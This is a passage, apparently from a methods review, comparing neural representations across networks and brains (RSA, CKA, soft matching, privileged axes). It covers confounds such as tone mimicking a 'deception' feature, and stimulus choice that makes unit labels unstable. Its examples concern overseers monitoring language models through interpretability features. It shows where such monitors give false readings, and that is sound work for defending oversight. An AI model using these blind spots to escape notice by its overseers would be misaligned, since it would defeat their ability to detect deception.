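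The information about lying is still in the network. Multiplying both rotated values by 0.71 and adding them gives 2 for the lies and 0 for the truths, and a probe trained on enough examples would find that direction. But the score of 1 doesn't identify the direction or show whether a feature already labelled "deception" points that way. A score that rotation doesn't change cannot by itself support a claim about one feature, even if the columns are SAE features. If a rotation replaced 10,000 labelled features with 10,000 random mixtures of them, hardly any label would still fit, but RSA and linear CKA would give the same scores.

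### Matching single units

Other measures keep the axes. If two systems have the same number of units, one-to-one matching looks for the best way to pair them:

d = min ‖X − YP‖

The formula is the same as for Procrustes distance, except that P can only reorder the columns, not mix them. A version based on correlations finds the pairing with the highest average correlation between paired units. For the toy network and its rotated copy, the best pairing gives 0.71. For the copy with one unit tripled, it gives 1, because correlation ignores the scale of each unit. By contrast, RSA's score was 1 for the rotated copy and 0.59 for the copy with the tripled unit.

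Strict pairing fails when one system has more units. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, solved this by letting units split. They treat the problem as one of moving goods between warehouses. Each of X's Nₓ units holds 1/Nₓ of the total stock, each of Y's Nᵧ units must receive 1/Nᵧ, and moving stock from unit i to unit j costs the squared distance between their columns. If Pᵢⱼ is the amount moved from i to j, the soft matching distance is

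d = √( min Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² )

where the minimum is over all ways of emptying the first set of warehouses and filling the second. With equal numbers of units, the cheapest plan never needs to split any stock, and the result is the one-to-one distance apart from a constant factor. As before, there is also a version that maximises the average correlation.

A simpler method matches every unit in one system to its best partner in the other, even if several units share the same partner. Khosla and Williams show how this can fail using networks X and Y, which have three units each and nothing in common, and network Z, whose six units include copies of all of theirs. The method gives a score of 1 to X and Z and to Y and Z, but 0 to X and Y. Wide networks therefore look similar to everything under this method. Soft matching has to use all of Z's units, so it gives X and Z a score of 0.5, and Y and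 Z the same.

Matching every unit is a weakness when some units are noise. Kapoor, Williams and Khosla (2026), in *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence*, simulated a reference system with 100 units and two candidate models. The first model had counterparts for all 100 units plus 60 units of pure noise. The second had 100 units, but only 80 had counterparts. Soft matching gave the second, worse model the higher score, 0.415 to 0.339. A version that can leave some units unmatched gave the first model the higher score, 0.715 to 0.645. A low matching score can therefore reflect noisy recordings. It can also arise when two networks hold the same features in different superpositions, as Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) show in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*.

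Stricter measures can reveal differences that more flexible ones miss. Khosla and Williams compared four networks trained to recognise objects with fMRI responses from four people who had each seen the same 1,000 images. They looked at three visual pathways in the brain, including the ventral stream, which is associated with recognising objects. Regression, the more flexible measure, gave similar scores across networks and pathways. Soft matching, which is stricter, gave higher scores to the ventral stream than to the other pathways. Within the ventral stream, it gave higher scores to convolutional networks, whose design was partly inspired by the visual system, than to transformers. Many neuroscientists would have expected these results, which counts somewhat in favour of soft matching, though agreeing with expectations isn't enough to show that a measure is right.

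### Do brains and networks have preferred axes?

Matching units makes sense only if the units are more than an arbitrary set of axes. Researchers can test this by rotating one system at random and matching its units to the other system's again. If the axes are arbitrary, the match score should stay the same on average. If it falls, the two systems' original axes have something in common that random axes lack.

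Khosla and Williams ran this test on image-recognition networks, rotating one network's activations by gradually larger amounts. The soft matching score fell steadily in both early and late layers, whether the networks differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the work to several kinds of brain data. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and training goals, and between brains and networks that process the same sense. *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* notes that some artificial networks also have units selective for particular categories, although those categories have no special importance for the networks. People's selective responses to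 faces or food may therefore not reflect how much these things matter to them.

The effect exists in language models but is much weaker. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026), which Khosla co-supervised, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues tested 12 models from six families. They used the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a model adds its output. For each unit in a target system, they found the single best-correlated unit in a language model on one set of stimuli, then measured that pair's correlation on held-out stimuli.

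When the target was another language model reading the same 627 sentences, the average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The drop is reliable, since it appeared in all 12 pairs of models, but random axes still produced more than nine tenths of the score. This is partly because each target unit is matched with the best of hundreds or thousands of units, and the best of so many will correlate with it to some extent. The score of 0.27 alone doesn't show how little the original axes contribute.

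The brain data came from two experiments in which people read the same sentences in a scanner. De Varda and colleagues kept only the most reliable voxels in the brain's language areas. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and again every model showed the drop. These are falls of 17 and 27 per cent, but from a very low base. A correlation of 0.065 accounts for about 0.4 per cent of a voxel's variation, though some of that variation is noise that no model could predict.

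The third kind of target was closer to what an overseer needs. It included people's ratings of 13,372 words for how pleasant, arousing and controllable the things they name are. The best single units matched these ratings better than the best rotated axes, by 0.032 on average, and the advantage appeared in 9 of the 12 models. The average advantage was 0.054 for ratings of how strongly people experience a thing through each of six senses, and 0.018 for grammatical correctness.

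de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that would give the best match. It beat the original axes for every model and every target, usually by a wide margin, and a single rotation could serve all the linguistic targets at once. They conclude that the axes of language models are "partially canonical", meaning that they are neither arbitrary nor the best available. In image-recognition networks and the sensory areas of the brain, the original axes come much closer to the best rotation.

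Most of the preference for particular axes seems to come from training. de Varda and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in random seed. The models came from Pythia, an open family whose developers saved copies throughout training. Before training, the original axes had an average advantage of 0.003 over rotated ones, which was indistinguishable from zero. The advantage grew fastest late in training and ended at 0.014. One possible cause is the standard training procedure, the Adam optimiser, which scales the update to each weight separately and so treats the original axes differently from rotated ones. The models also apply a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, to each neuron inside their layers. That step does not act directly on the residual stream, which may be one reason researchers who argued in 2026 that single neurons are interpretable looked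 mainly at those neurons.

A preferred axis need not have a single meaning, since a unit can track pleasantness better than a random direction would and still respond to several unrelated things. de Varda and colleagues also distinguish whether an axis recurs in other systems from whether it matches something people can name.

### Which claims a comparison could support

RSA, linear CKA and Procrustes distance are best suited to the relation claim. They are unaffected by rotation, which is harmless here because the claim is about how features lie relative to each other. The items compared should be features instead of sentences. A researcher could take the directions labelled with emotions such as guilt, shame and pride, compute the distances between them, and correlate these with people's judgements of how different the emotions are. With 40 features, the row for guilt contains 39 distances,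 so it can be checked separately from the rest. Comparing activations for 1,000 sentences would instead test whether the two systems group the sentences alike. Canonical correlation and regression are poorly suited to the relation claim because they are unaffected by stretching, which can turn near neighbours into distant ones.

Testing the label claim requires one of the two tables to contain people's judgements of whether the concept applies. Regression from activations to those judgements amounts to training a probe, which can show that some direction tracks the concept, but not that the feature already labelled "deception" does. To test that feature, a researcher would correlate its values with the judgements, without rotation or fitting. The comparison of single units with word ratings comes close to this, but researchers search for the best unit first, so they don't test a label proposed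 beforehand.

Any of the measures could provide evidence for the origin claim if the researcher also applies it to an untrained network with the same architecture, using the same stimuli. Agreement between two trained networks is not enough, since it may come from the input text or a shared design. The Pythia comparison is informative because it includes the models before training.

None of the measures can show that a model uses a feature, because they all work from recorded responses. Diedrichsen and Kriegeskorte place tests of cause and effect outside the scope of their methods. A feature left over from earlier training could match people's judgements just as well as one that later layers still use.

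## Confounded stimuli

A confound is a property that varies with the property of interest and can produce the same result. When a "deception" feature responds to menacing fiction, menace is the confound, because the excerpts used to label the feature were both deceitful and menacing. Whether a property counts as a confound depends on the claim. Texture is a confound for the claim that a brain area represents shape, but not for the weaker claim that the area distinguishes dogs from aeroplanes.

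A confound between two properties can raise an RSA score only if the distances between stimuli in one property follow the distances in the other. Predicting which category a stimulus belongs to is not enough. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, call this a second-order confound. They imagine one system that responds only to how objects reflect light and another that responds only to overall shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, and dogs differ from light bulbs in both. For objects like these, the two systems' dissimilarity matrices agree even though the systems respond to different properties.

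### The mimic and modulation effects

Dujmović and colleagues began with two simple systems whose workings they knew exactly. The stimuli were points on a plane, and the similarity of two points depended on the straight-line distance between them in one system and on the angle between them, as seen from the origin, in the other. One set of stimuli had clusters centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). These centres are 9.9 units and 76 degrees apart, so points in different clusters are far apart on both measures, and the two systems' matrices were highly correlated. Another set had clusters centred on (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 units apart, but the angle between them is zero, and the correlation was low even though neither system had changed.

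Dujmović and colleagues call the high score a *mimic effect*. The systems rely on different properties, but their geometries are similar because those properties vary together in the stimuli. The researchers use the term *modulation effect* when the same two systems score differently on different stimuli.

They then produced both effects in image-recognition networks. They trained one network on ordinary photographs from ten categories. They trained other networks of the same design on the photographs with a single pixel added to each, in a position that revealed the category. In one condition, they chose the ten positions so that the distances between them had a rank correlation above 0.9 with the first network's distances between categories. In two other conditions, the correlation was near zero or negative. The networks trained with the pixel classified photographs perfectly when it was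 present but did little better than chance without it.

On photographs with the pixel, the networks trained on the matched positions scored close to the noise ceiling, about as high as two ordinary networks score with each other. The networks trained on the other positions scored much lower. On photographs without the pixel, all the networks scored low.

Dujmović and colleagues next compared networks with two macaque monkeys. They used existing recordings from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway that helps to recognise objects, made while the monkeys viewed 3,200 images from eight categories. They added a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels to each image, positioned to match the distances between categories in the monkeys' recordings, and trained networks that relied entirely on the patch. These networks matched the monkeys' geometry as well as a network trained on ordinary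 images did (t(23) = 0.89, p = 0.38). When the researchers compared individual images instead of category averages, the patch networks scored higher than the ordinary one, according to the supplement to *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, an earlier version of the same preprint. The monkeys had never seen the patches, so the agreement cannot mean that both the monkeys and the networks represented them.

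In both experiments, the researchers had copied the target's geometry into the stimuli, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Their last study avoids this objection. It used recordings of human inferior temporal cortex for 92 images of human and animal faces, human and animal bodies, and natural and artificial objects. The researchers placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of these categories, not the brain data. Pixels for animate things were closer to one another than to those for inanimate things, and pixels for faces were closer to one another than to those for bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels again matched the brain as well as an ordinary network did (t(28) = 0.46, p = 0.65), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the first two scores are equal, but the result suggests that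 any property that follows the same hierarchy, such as colour or texture, could produce much of the usual match.

### Confounds in existing data

Dujmović and colleagues accept that their studies do not show whether confounds produced the matches in published work. There is some evidence that this happens. The texture-reliant networks Grujičić discusses are a likely case, because their geometries still resemble that of human inferior temporal cortex.

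Category structure affects CKA too. According to *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026), when the images span many categories, CKA mostly measures whether both networks can sort them into those categories. The networks with the lowest capacity were the most similar, perhaps because they could not represent anything beyond the categories. Using only pictures of dog breeds removed the category signal and revealed dissimilarities between networks of different designs. Symmetries among the stimuli can also make RSA scores misleading (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, 2026).

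Malhotra and Bowers (2024), in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, found that image backgrounds are a confound in the monkey recordings used by Brain-Score. This benchmark is meant to measure how similarly networks and brains recognise objects, and it ranks networks by how well a regression from their activations predicts neural responses. Malhotra and Bowers tested four networks on 168 pairs of images that showed the same object from the same viewpoint against different backgrounds. When a network was given one image of a pair and the monkey had seen the other, the share of neural variance predicted fell by more than half.

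The images show objects on random backgrounds, so the background doesn't reveal which object is present. But the network and the monkey normally see the same background in each image, so a response to it still improves the prediction. The fall in the score probably overstates the background's contribution, because a wrong background also adds errors. If object and background contribute independently and the score is a squared correlation, the background needs to supply only 30 per cent of the predicted variance to halve the score, since 0.7² = 0.49, though that is still a large share for something that isn't part of the object.

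### Language models and brain recordings

Many studies, listed in *From Language to Cognition* (2025), have found that language models can account for a substantial part of the variation in people's brain responses to the same text. In an influential 2021 study, Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. In one set, GPT2-XL accounted for all the variance that was not due to noise. Untrained models also did surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer, the design behind most language models, is inherently brain-like.

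In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same recordings, concentrating on two fMRI experiments in which people read short passages and had their brains scanned once after each sentence. Earlier researchers had split the sentences at random between fitting the regression and testing it. Scans taken close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading, so the fitting data often contained near-copies of a test sentence's scan. Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained no language, only which passage a scan came from and how close in time it was to the others. It outperformed GPT2-XL and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variance that GPT2-XL explained in the two experiments.

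They then held out whole passages for testing. Sentence length and position within the passage now accounted for 98 and 100 per cent of what untrained GPT2-XL explained. The researchers had represented each sentence by the sum of its tokens' activations. Part of each activation is positive on average, so longer sentences have larger sums even in an untrained network. The network also adds a fixed vector for each position in the text, which identifies the position even when the vectors are random.

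For the trained model, they added more complex predictors one at a time and measured how much of GPT2-XL's explained variance the combined set accounted for:

| Predictors | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length and position | 39.1% | 60.7% |
| Adding word vectors that ignore context | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Adding the sense of each word in context | 86.2% | 92.5% |
| Adding sentence structure | 89.9% | 97.8% |

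The second row damages the claim that the model and the brain process context in similar ways, because the meanings of individual words are a confound for that claim and little evidence remains after accounting for them. It does not damage the weaker claim that both represent word meanings, since word meaning is then the property of interest and only length and position need ruling out.

It can also be unclear whether a simple variable is a confound. In the second set of recordings, from electrodes on the brains of five people reading eight-word sentences, a word's position in the sentence accounted for 82 per cent of what GPT2-XL explained. But Feghhi and colleagues note that this positional signal is probably related to how readers build up the meaning of a sentence. Position may therefore stand in for the process the researchers want to study. In the third set, in which people listened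 to stories, GPT2-XL did no better than chance.

These data sets are small, and Feghhi and colleagues say complex predictors might have a much larger advantage with more data per person. *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and Song, 2025) is a follow-up covering many more models, methods and recordings. It found that position and word rate did about as well as trained models and fully accounted for the success of untrained ones. It adds that many studies in the field avoid these problems.

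More careful studies still find a match between language models and the brain. *From Language to Cognition* used stricter benchmarks and found that the match with the brain's language areas mainly reflects formal linguistic structure. Larger models did not reliably match the brain better once the number of features was controlled. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports that models predict brain activity in people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. But neither word surprisal nor information compression explained which layers predicted best, so the match is weak evidence of shared computation.

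Another approach is to remove the match and test whether the model gets worse. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained models to lose their resemblance to brain recordings while keeping their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models that kept the resemblance. If the match had come only from sentence length and position, losing it should have done little harm. The result is still compatible with a match that comes mostly from word meanings, because a model that lost information about word meanings would also do worse.

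### A fault of the design or of the measure?

Defenders of RSA can reply that a confound is a fault of the experiment rather than the measure. RSA correctly shows that two geometries are similar, and the mistake is in what people infer from this. Dujmović and colleagues largely agree, writing that their results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". They recommend building a dissimilarity matrix from an explicit hypothesis, such as that brightness drives the responses, and comparing it with the observed matrix. In another early version of the preprint, *The pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis*, they also argue that a good match is a poor reason to select a model, although a bad match can rule one out because a correct model of a brain would have to reproduce its geometry.

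The reply seems right, since changing the measure wouldn't have helped with the backgrounds or the sentence lengths, where the researchers used regression. But it is less useful when both systems are complex and nobody knows what either responds to, because then researchers can't tell which properties the design should separate. Comparisons between brains and networks are usually like this.

### Remedies

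The most direct remedy is to vary the two properties independently. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, argue that RSA studies of networks and brains will have to manipulate images in this way. *Dorsolateral prefrontal activity supports a cognitive space organization of cognitive control* is a brain-imaging study of whether similar kinds of mental conflict produce similar brain activity. The kind of conflict was correlated with where the stimuli appeared, so the researchers varied the locations between participants and used a regression to separate the two influences on similarity.

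This becomes hard as the number of properties grows. Ten yes-or-no properties have 1,024 combinations, and some combinations hardly occur in natural text or photographs. Researchers therefore often make statistical corrections instead. One of these is partial correlation, which estimates how strongly x and y would correlate if z did not vary:

r(x, y without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

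Suppose a model's dissimilarity matrix and a human one correlate at 0.6, and their correlations with a matrix of differences in tone are 0.8 and 0.75. The numerator of the partial correlation is 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0, so tone accounts for all the agreement. But this correction works only if the researcher measures tone well. If noisy ratings reduce the correlations with tone to 0.64 and 0.6, the partial correlation is 0.35, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model and the people agree about something besides tone. It is also a mistake to correct for too much. If betraying trust is part of what people mean by deception, removing everything that correlates with betrayal removes part of the concept.

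A related correction divides the explained variance among the predictors. In the first reading experiment, sentence length and position explained 0.0147 of the variance in brain responses, GPT2-XL explained 0.0315, and all of them together explained 0.0340. We can divide this as follows:

- Only GPT2-XL explains 0.0340 − 0.0147 = 0.0193.
- Only length and position explain 0.0340 − 0.0315 = 0.0025.
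- Either can explain the remaining 0.0122.

The shared part is 39 per cent of GPT2-XL's total (first row of the table above). The calculation doesn't show whether the brain responds to sentence length or to something else GPT2-XL represents that increases with length. Feghhi and colleagues also warn that the method becomes impractical with many groups of predictors, and that noise may bias it against large sets of predictors.

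These remedies can't remove a confound that nobody has thought of, because researchers can balance or correct for a property only after identifying it. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully eliminates confounds when complex systems respond to stimuli as rich as photographs. Medical researchers deal with unknown confounds by randomly assigning patients to treatments. We can't randomly assign texts to be honest or deceptive in the same way, because making an honest text deceptive means changing either its words or the facts around it.

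### A tone feature that passes for deception

Suppose a developer tests a feature labelled "deception" on 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts. The deceptive texts are mostly threats and scams, and the honest ones are mostly friendly advice:

| | Negative tone | Other tone |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 90 | 10 |
| Honest | 10 | 90 |

The feature is active on every text with a negative tone and on no others, so it correctly flags 90 of the 100 deceptive texts and correctly ignores 90 of the 100 honest ones. Its accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90 per cent. If the developer balances the set so that half of each group is negative, the same feature flags 50 deceptive and 50 honest texts, and its accuracy falls to 50 per cent, no better than guessing.

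The unbalanced test can also lead the developer to choose the wrong feature. Suppose another feature tracks deception but misclassifies 15 per cent of texts, whatever their tone, so it scores 85 per cent on both sets. A developer who searched thousands of SAE features for the best score on the unbalanced set would still pick the tone feature. A label written from a feature's strongest examples could be wrong for a similar reason if those examples share a tone.

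The developer could check for this confound without collecting new texts by measuring accuracy separately within each tone. The tone feature is active on all 100 negative texts, so it can't distinguish the 90 deceptive ones from the 10 honest ones. But only 20 of the 200 texts separate tone from deception, and with 10 honest negative texts, one unusual text changes the false alarm rate by 10 percentage points. Tone also varies in degree, so if the deceptive negative texts are harsher than the honest ones, a feature for harshness could still do well after the developer balances the counts.

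Comparisons between features can have the same confound. Grouping emotions by tone alone would put guilt, shame and grief close together and far from joy, roughly as people do. A model that tracked little besides tone could therefore score well on the relation claim, so researchers who study emotion directions have to remove such influences.

A more careful developer might keep the reply the same and change the facts. "It's already in your account" is honest if the refund has gone through and a lie if nobody has started it. The reply's tone and length are now the same in both conditions. But words like "nobody" or "not" may appear only in the text that sets up the lie, so a feature for negation could score 100 per cent.

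## Which stimuli are shown

Even after removing every confound from a test, a developer has to decide which texts to include. A dissimilarity matrix covers only the stimuli in the experiment, and a label is based only on the excerpts someone read before writing it, but the label claim is about all the text the model will process. Two researchers who choose different stimuli can get different answers about the same model, even if both sets are free of confounds.

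### One network, two geometries

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth demonstrate the problem with a network of only four units. Its stimuli are directions on a circle, and each unit has a preferred direction, 90 degrees from the next. A unit's response is the cosine of the angle between the stimulus and its preferred direction, or zero if the cosine is negative, so it responds to half the circle. The first unit's preferred direction, φ, is arbitrary. These are the four units' responses for two choices of φ:

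| Stimulus | φ = 0° | φ = 45° |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) |
| 90° | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) |
| 180° | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) |
| 270° | (0, 0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 0.71, 0.71) |

The inner product of two neighbouring stimuli is sin φ cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and reaches 0.5 at 45 degrees. Opposite stimuli always have an inner product of 0. When φ is 0, all four stimuli are therefore equally far apart, and you can't tell from their geometry that they came from a circle. At 45 degrees, neighbours are closer together than opposites. Linear CKA between the 0-degree and 45-degree versions is 0.82.

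Both versions contain the same information. If we multiply each unit's preferred direction by its response and add the results, we recover the stimulus exactly, whatever φ is.

Turning the units by 45 degrees has the same effect as turning the stimuli by 45 degrees the other way. A researcher could therefore get both geometries from a single network by testing it at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and then at 45, 135, 225 and 315. Neither set is confounded, and there is no reason to prefer either.

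The effect also appears in networks that learn from images. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained 1,000 small networks to reproduce 180 rotated copies of one handwritten character. Units in the middle layers came to respond most strongly to different rotations, and their starting angle varied by chance from network to network. Among networks with 15 active units, the similarity between two copies 25 degrees apart depended strongly on the starting angle (r = 0.76), but the quality of the reproductions did not (r = 0.03). CKA between two networks fell as their starting angles diverged (r = −0.91). Someone who relied on CKA would conclude that these networks represent the character differently, although they reproduce it equally well.

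The problem disappears if turning the stimuli merely rotates or reflects the activations, in the same way for every stimulus. Some architectures guarantee this by design. It also fades when many units cover the circle densely. With n units that each respond to half the circle, where n is a multiple of four, the normalised similarity varies over a range of

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

This is 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. But the units must stay broadly tuned, since narrowly tuned units leave large gaps even when there are many. Training can also undo the benefit of extra units. In some runs, a network's 15 units collapsed onto four directions, and in others a penalty on total activation left only four active. SAEs use the same kind of penalty, so comparisons between the features of two SAEs may be more affected by this problem than comparisons between raw activations.

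Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth don't think the dependence on φ is always a fault, because it is informative about whether single units stand for single directions. The two versions are also equivalent only for tasks in which no direction is special, and treating upright images differently may help a network recognise objects. This problem is probably limited for an overseer, because most important concepts, such as deception, aren't circular like months or hours. Labels also depend on the choice of stimuli in a more ordinary way.

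### A unit with a different meaning in each dataset

In an early study of this, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) examined the final layer of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran sentences from several sources through the model and read the ones that most activated a given unit. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs, the top Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and the top sentences from novels showed characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Anyone who used only one of these sources would have found a clear and convincing label for the unit.

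To find out how common this was, the researchers collected the ten strongest sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen units and 33 random directions, along with 29 sets of ten random sentences. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether it was random. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for units, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random sets. Because patterns were about as common for random directions as for units, a clear pattern among the strongest examples is hardly any evidence that a unit is special. Each unit also had an average of 2.5 different patterns across four sources of text.

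Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences from different sources occupy different regions of the activation space, so the farthest sentences in a given direction differ from source to source. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the farthest ones often resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Readers also contributed to the illusion. One found patterns in 56 per cent of the sets, and another found an average of 1.6 patterns per set.

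A few unusual sentences also came up repeatedly. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the ten strongest activators for 56 of BERT's 768 units, and the most distant one per cent of the Quora sentences filled 48 per cent of the top places. Removing these outliers did not eliminate the illusion.

Some directions did keep their meaning. The researchers divided each source into five groups by a unit's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Within a single source, 23 to 30 per cent of the pairs of units and words showed such a trend, against 1.7 per cent by chance. In all four sources, 1.9 per cent did. That is still far more than chance would produce in all four at once, but most of the apparent regularities were specific to one kind of text.

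Later researchers have reduced the problem but not eliminated it. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that units which predict one particular next word should be less vulnerable. Its strongest examples for each unit came from at least two parts of a varied text collection, but it did not examine weaker activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), on SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, found that features were more specific than units on average and easier to predict from their labels. For 82 per cent of the features, no unit in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not simply duplicate single units in those layers.

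But which SAE features can be labelled depends on the sample too. When Paulo and colleagues ran their sample through Gemma 2 9B in passages of 256 tokens, 15 per cent of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE were never active, so they couldn't be labelled from this text. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5 per cent were never active. An SAE with 16,000 features had fewer rare ones, which Paulo and colleagues take to mean that the larger SAE has more features specific to certain kinds of text. Larger SAEs may therefore need more varied text for their labels to be as trustworthy.

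### What the strongest examples leave out

Even within one source, the strongest examples cover only the top of a feature's activation range. If a feature is active on 10,000 tokens and the labeller reads the 40 strongest excerpts, at least 99 per cent of the activating tokens may not be reflected in the label. Someone monitoring the model will mostly see the weaker activations that the labeller did not read.

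A label based on the excerpts that activate a feature most strongly can be accurate for those excerpts but misleading when the feature is moderately active. Suppose a feature is highly active on fraud, half as active on pushy sales talk, and weakly active on polite excuses. Its top excerpts will all be about fraud, so its label will be "fraud". When the feature later reaches half its maximum while the model describes a product, the overseer will suspect fraud, though the model is only overselling.

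A sentence also contains many concepts, so a feature's strongest examples can share one that the feature doesn't track. Bolukbasi and colleagues also note that if a direction combines ten concepts, its ten strongest sentences might contain one example of each, and a reader would see no pattern. Units like BERT's, unlike SAE features, can take negative values, and the strongest examples leave out the sentences where those values are most negative.

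*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example of a label that was much too broad. The label described third-person singular verbs, but texts written to fit that description failed to activate the feature. The feature instead responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, the label was true of every example the labeller is likely to have seen.

Paulo and colleagues found that sampling from the whole range, an obvious remedy, can produce labels too broad to be useful. Neuroscientists have developed other ways of choosing and using stimuli, three of which could be applied to labels.

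### Resampling the stimuli

A common way to compare two models of the brain is to compute the difference between their scores for each person and test whether the average difference is zero. This shows whether the result would hold for new people, but not for new stimuli. Schütt and colleagues simulated two models that were equally accurate over a pool of 1,000 stimuli, then ran simulated experiments with small samples of those stimuli. A valid test would declare one model better in at most 5 per cent of the experiments. Tests that allowed only for differences between people declared one model better more often as the number of people grew, reaching 60 per cent of experiments with 40 people.

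Adding people made things worse because each sample of stimuli happened to favour one of the models slightly. With more people, the estimate of that accidental advantage became more precise, until the advantage looked like a real difference between the models.

A bootstrap estimates how much the score would vary with new stimuli. From an experiment with 50 stimuli, the researcher draws 50 at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher recomputes the score, repeats the procedure many times, and takes the spread of the scores as the estimate. In RSA, the researcher leaves out the distances between copies of the same stimulus, as well as the zeros on the diagonal.

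People and stimuli can be resampled together, but Schütt and colleagues found that the simple way of doing so counts measurement noise three times. Resampling only people, or only stimuli, counts it once. The three variances can be combined to correct this:

V = 2(V_people + V_stimuli) − V_both

The estimate then counts each of the three sources of variation once. For the noise, the count is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1. In simulations based on an image-recognition network, the estimate was accurate with at least 20 people and 40 stimuli. Tests that resampled the stimuli kept false alarms below 5 per cent.

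A developer could treat a label the same way. If the label correctly predicts whether a feature is active on 32 of 40 test texts, resampling the texts gives a range of roughly 68 to 92 per cent for its accuracy. If the 40 texts come from four novels, the developer should resample the novels instead. Four novels are too few to support a conclusion about fiction in general.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, made 100 resampled copies of an image collection, ran an automatic labelling method on each copy, and recorded the label it gave each unit. For each unit, they reported the smallest set of labels that covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. They tested two existing labelling methods on units of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. Network Dissection, which takes account of where in the image a unit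 is active, gave more stable and concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". A unit whose label changes from run to run probably shouldn't have a single label. The method would also work on SAE features and probes, but Yan and colleagues tested only vision models.

They also worked out how many stimuli are needed to choose among candidate labels. With N stimuli and C candidates, the measured accuracy of every candidate is within

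√( ln(2C/δ) / 2N )

of its true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 10,000 stimuli and δ = 0.05, this is 2.3 percentage points. But accuracy is a poor measure for rare concepts. If one text in 1,000 is deceptive, a feature that is never active is 99.9 per cent accurate. A better measure is how often a deceptive text activates the feature more strongly than an honest one. For this measure, the margin is 73 percentage points, because the 10,000 texts contain only about ten deceptive ones. The guarantee is then worthless.

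More basically, resampling can't add a kind of text that the dataset lacks. Unit 221 would still seem to be about songs no matter how often a researcher resampled the Quora questions.

### Stimuli on which rivals disagree

Random samples are inefficient when two explanations make the same prediction for most stimuli. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, instead created images on which two networks disagreed. Suppose network A should see a 3 and network B a 7. The score for an image is the smallest of four numbers:

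min{ p_A(3), 1 − p_A(7), p_B(7), 1 − p_B(3) }

Here p_A(3) is the probability A gives that the image contains a 3, and so on. The score is high only if each network gives a high probability to its own digit and a low probability to the other. A program starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the score. People then say what they see. Their answer can't agree with both networks, so it counts against at least one of them.

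One study tested nine digit-recognition models against the judgements of 30 people, using 100 ordinary images and 720 controversial ones, which two models confidently classified as different digits. Many of the controversial images looked like meaningless patterns to people. A model that had learned what images of each digit look like, rather than only how to tell the digits apart, matched human judgements best. But on the ordinary images alone, models trained only to tell digits apart predicted people's answers better, so the choice of stimuli changed which model matched people best. No model reached the noise ceiling on the full set of images, or in a second experiment with 60 people and photographs of objects.

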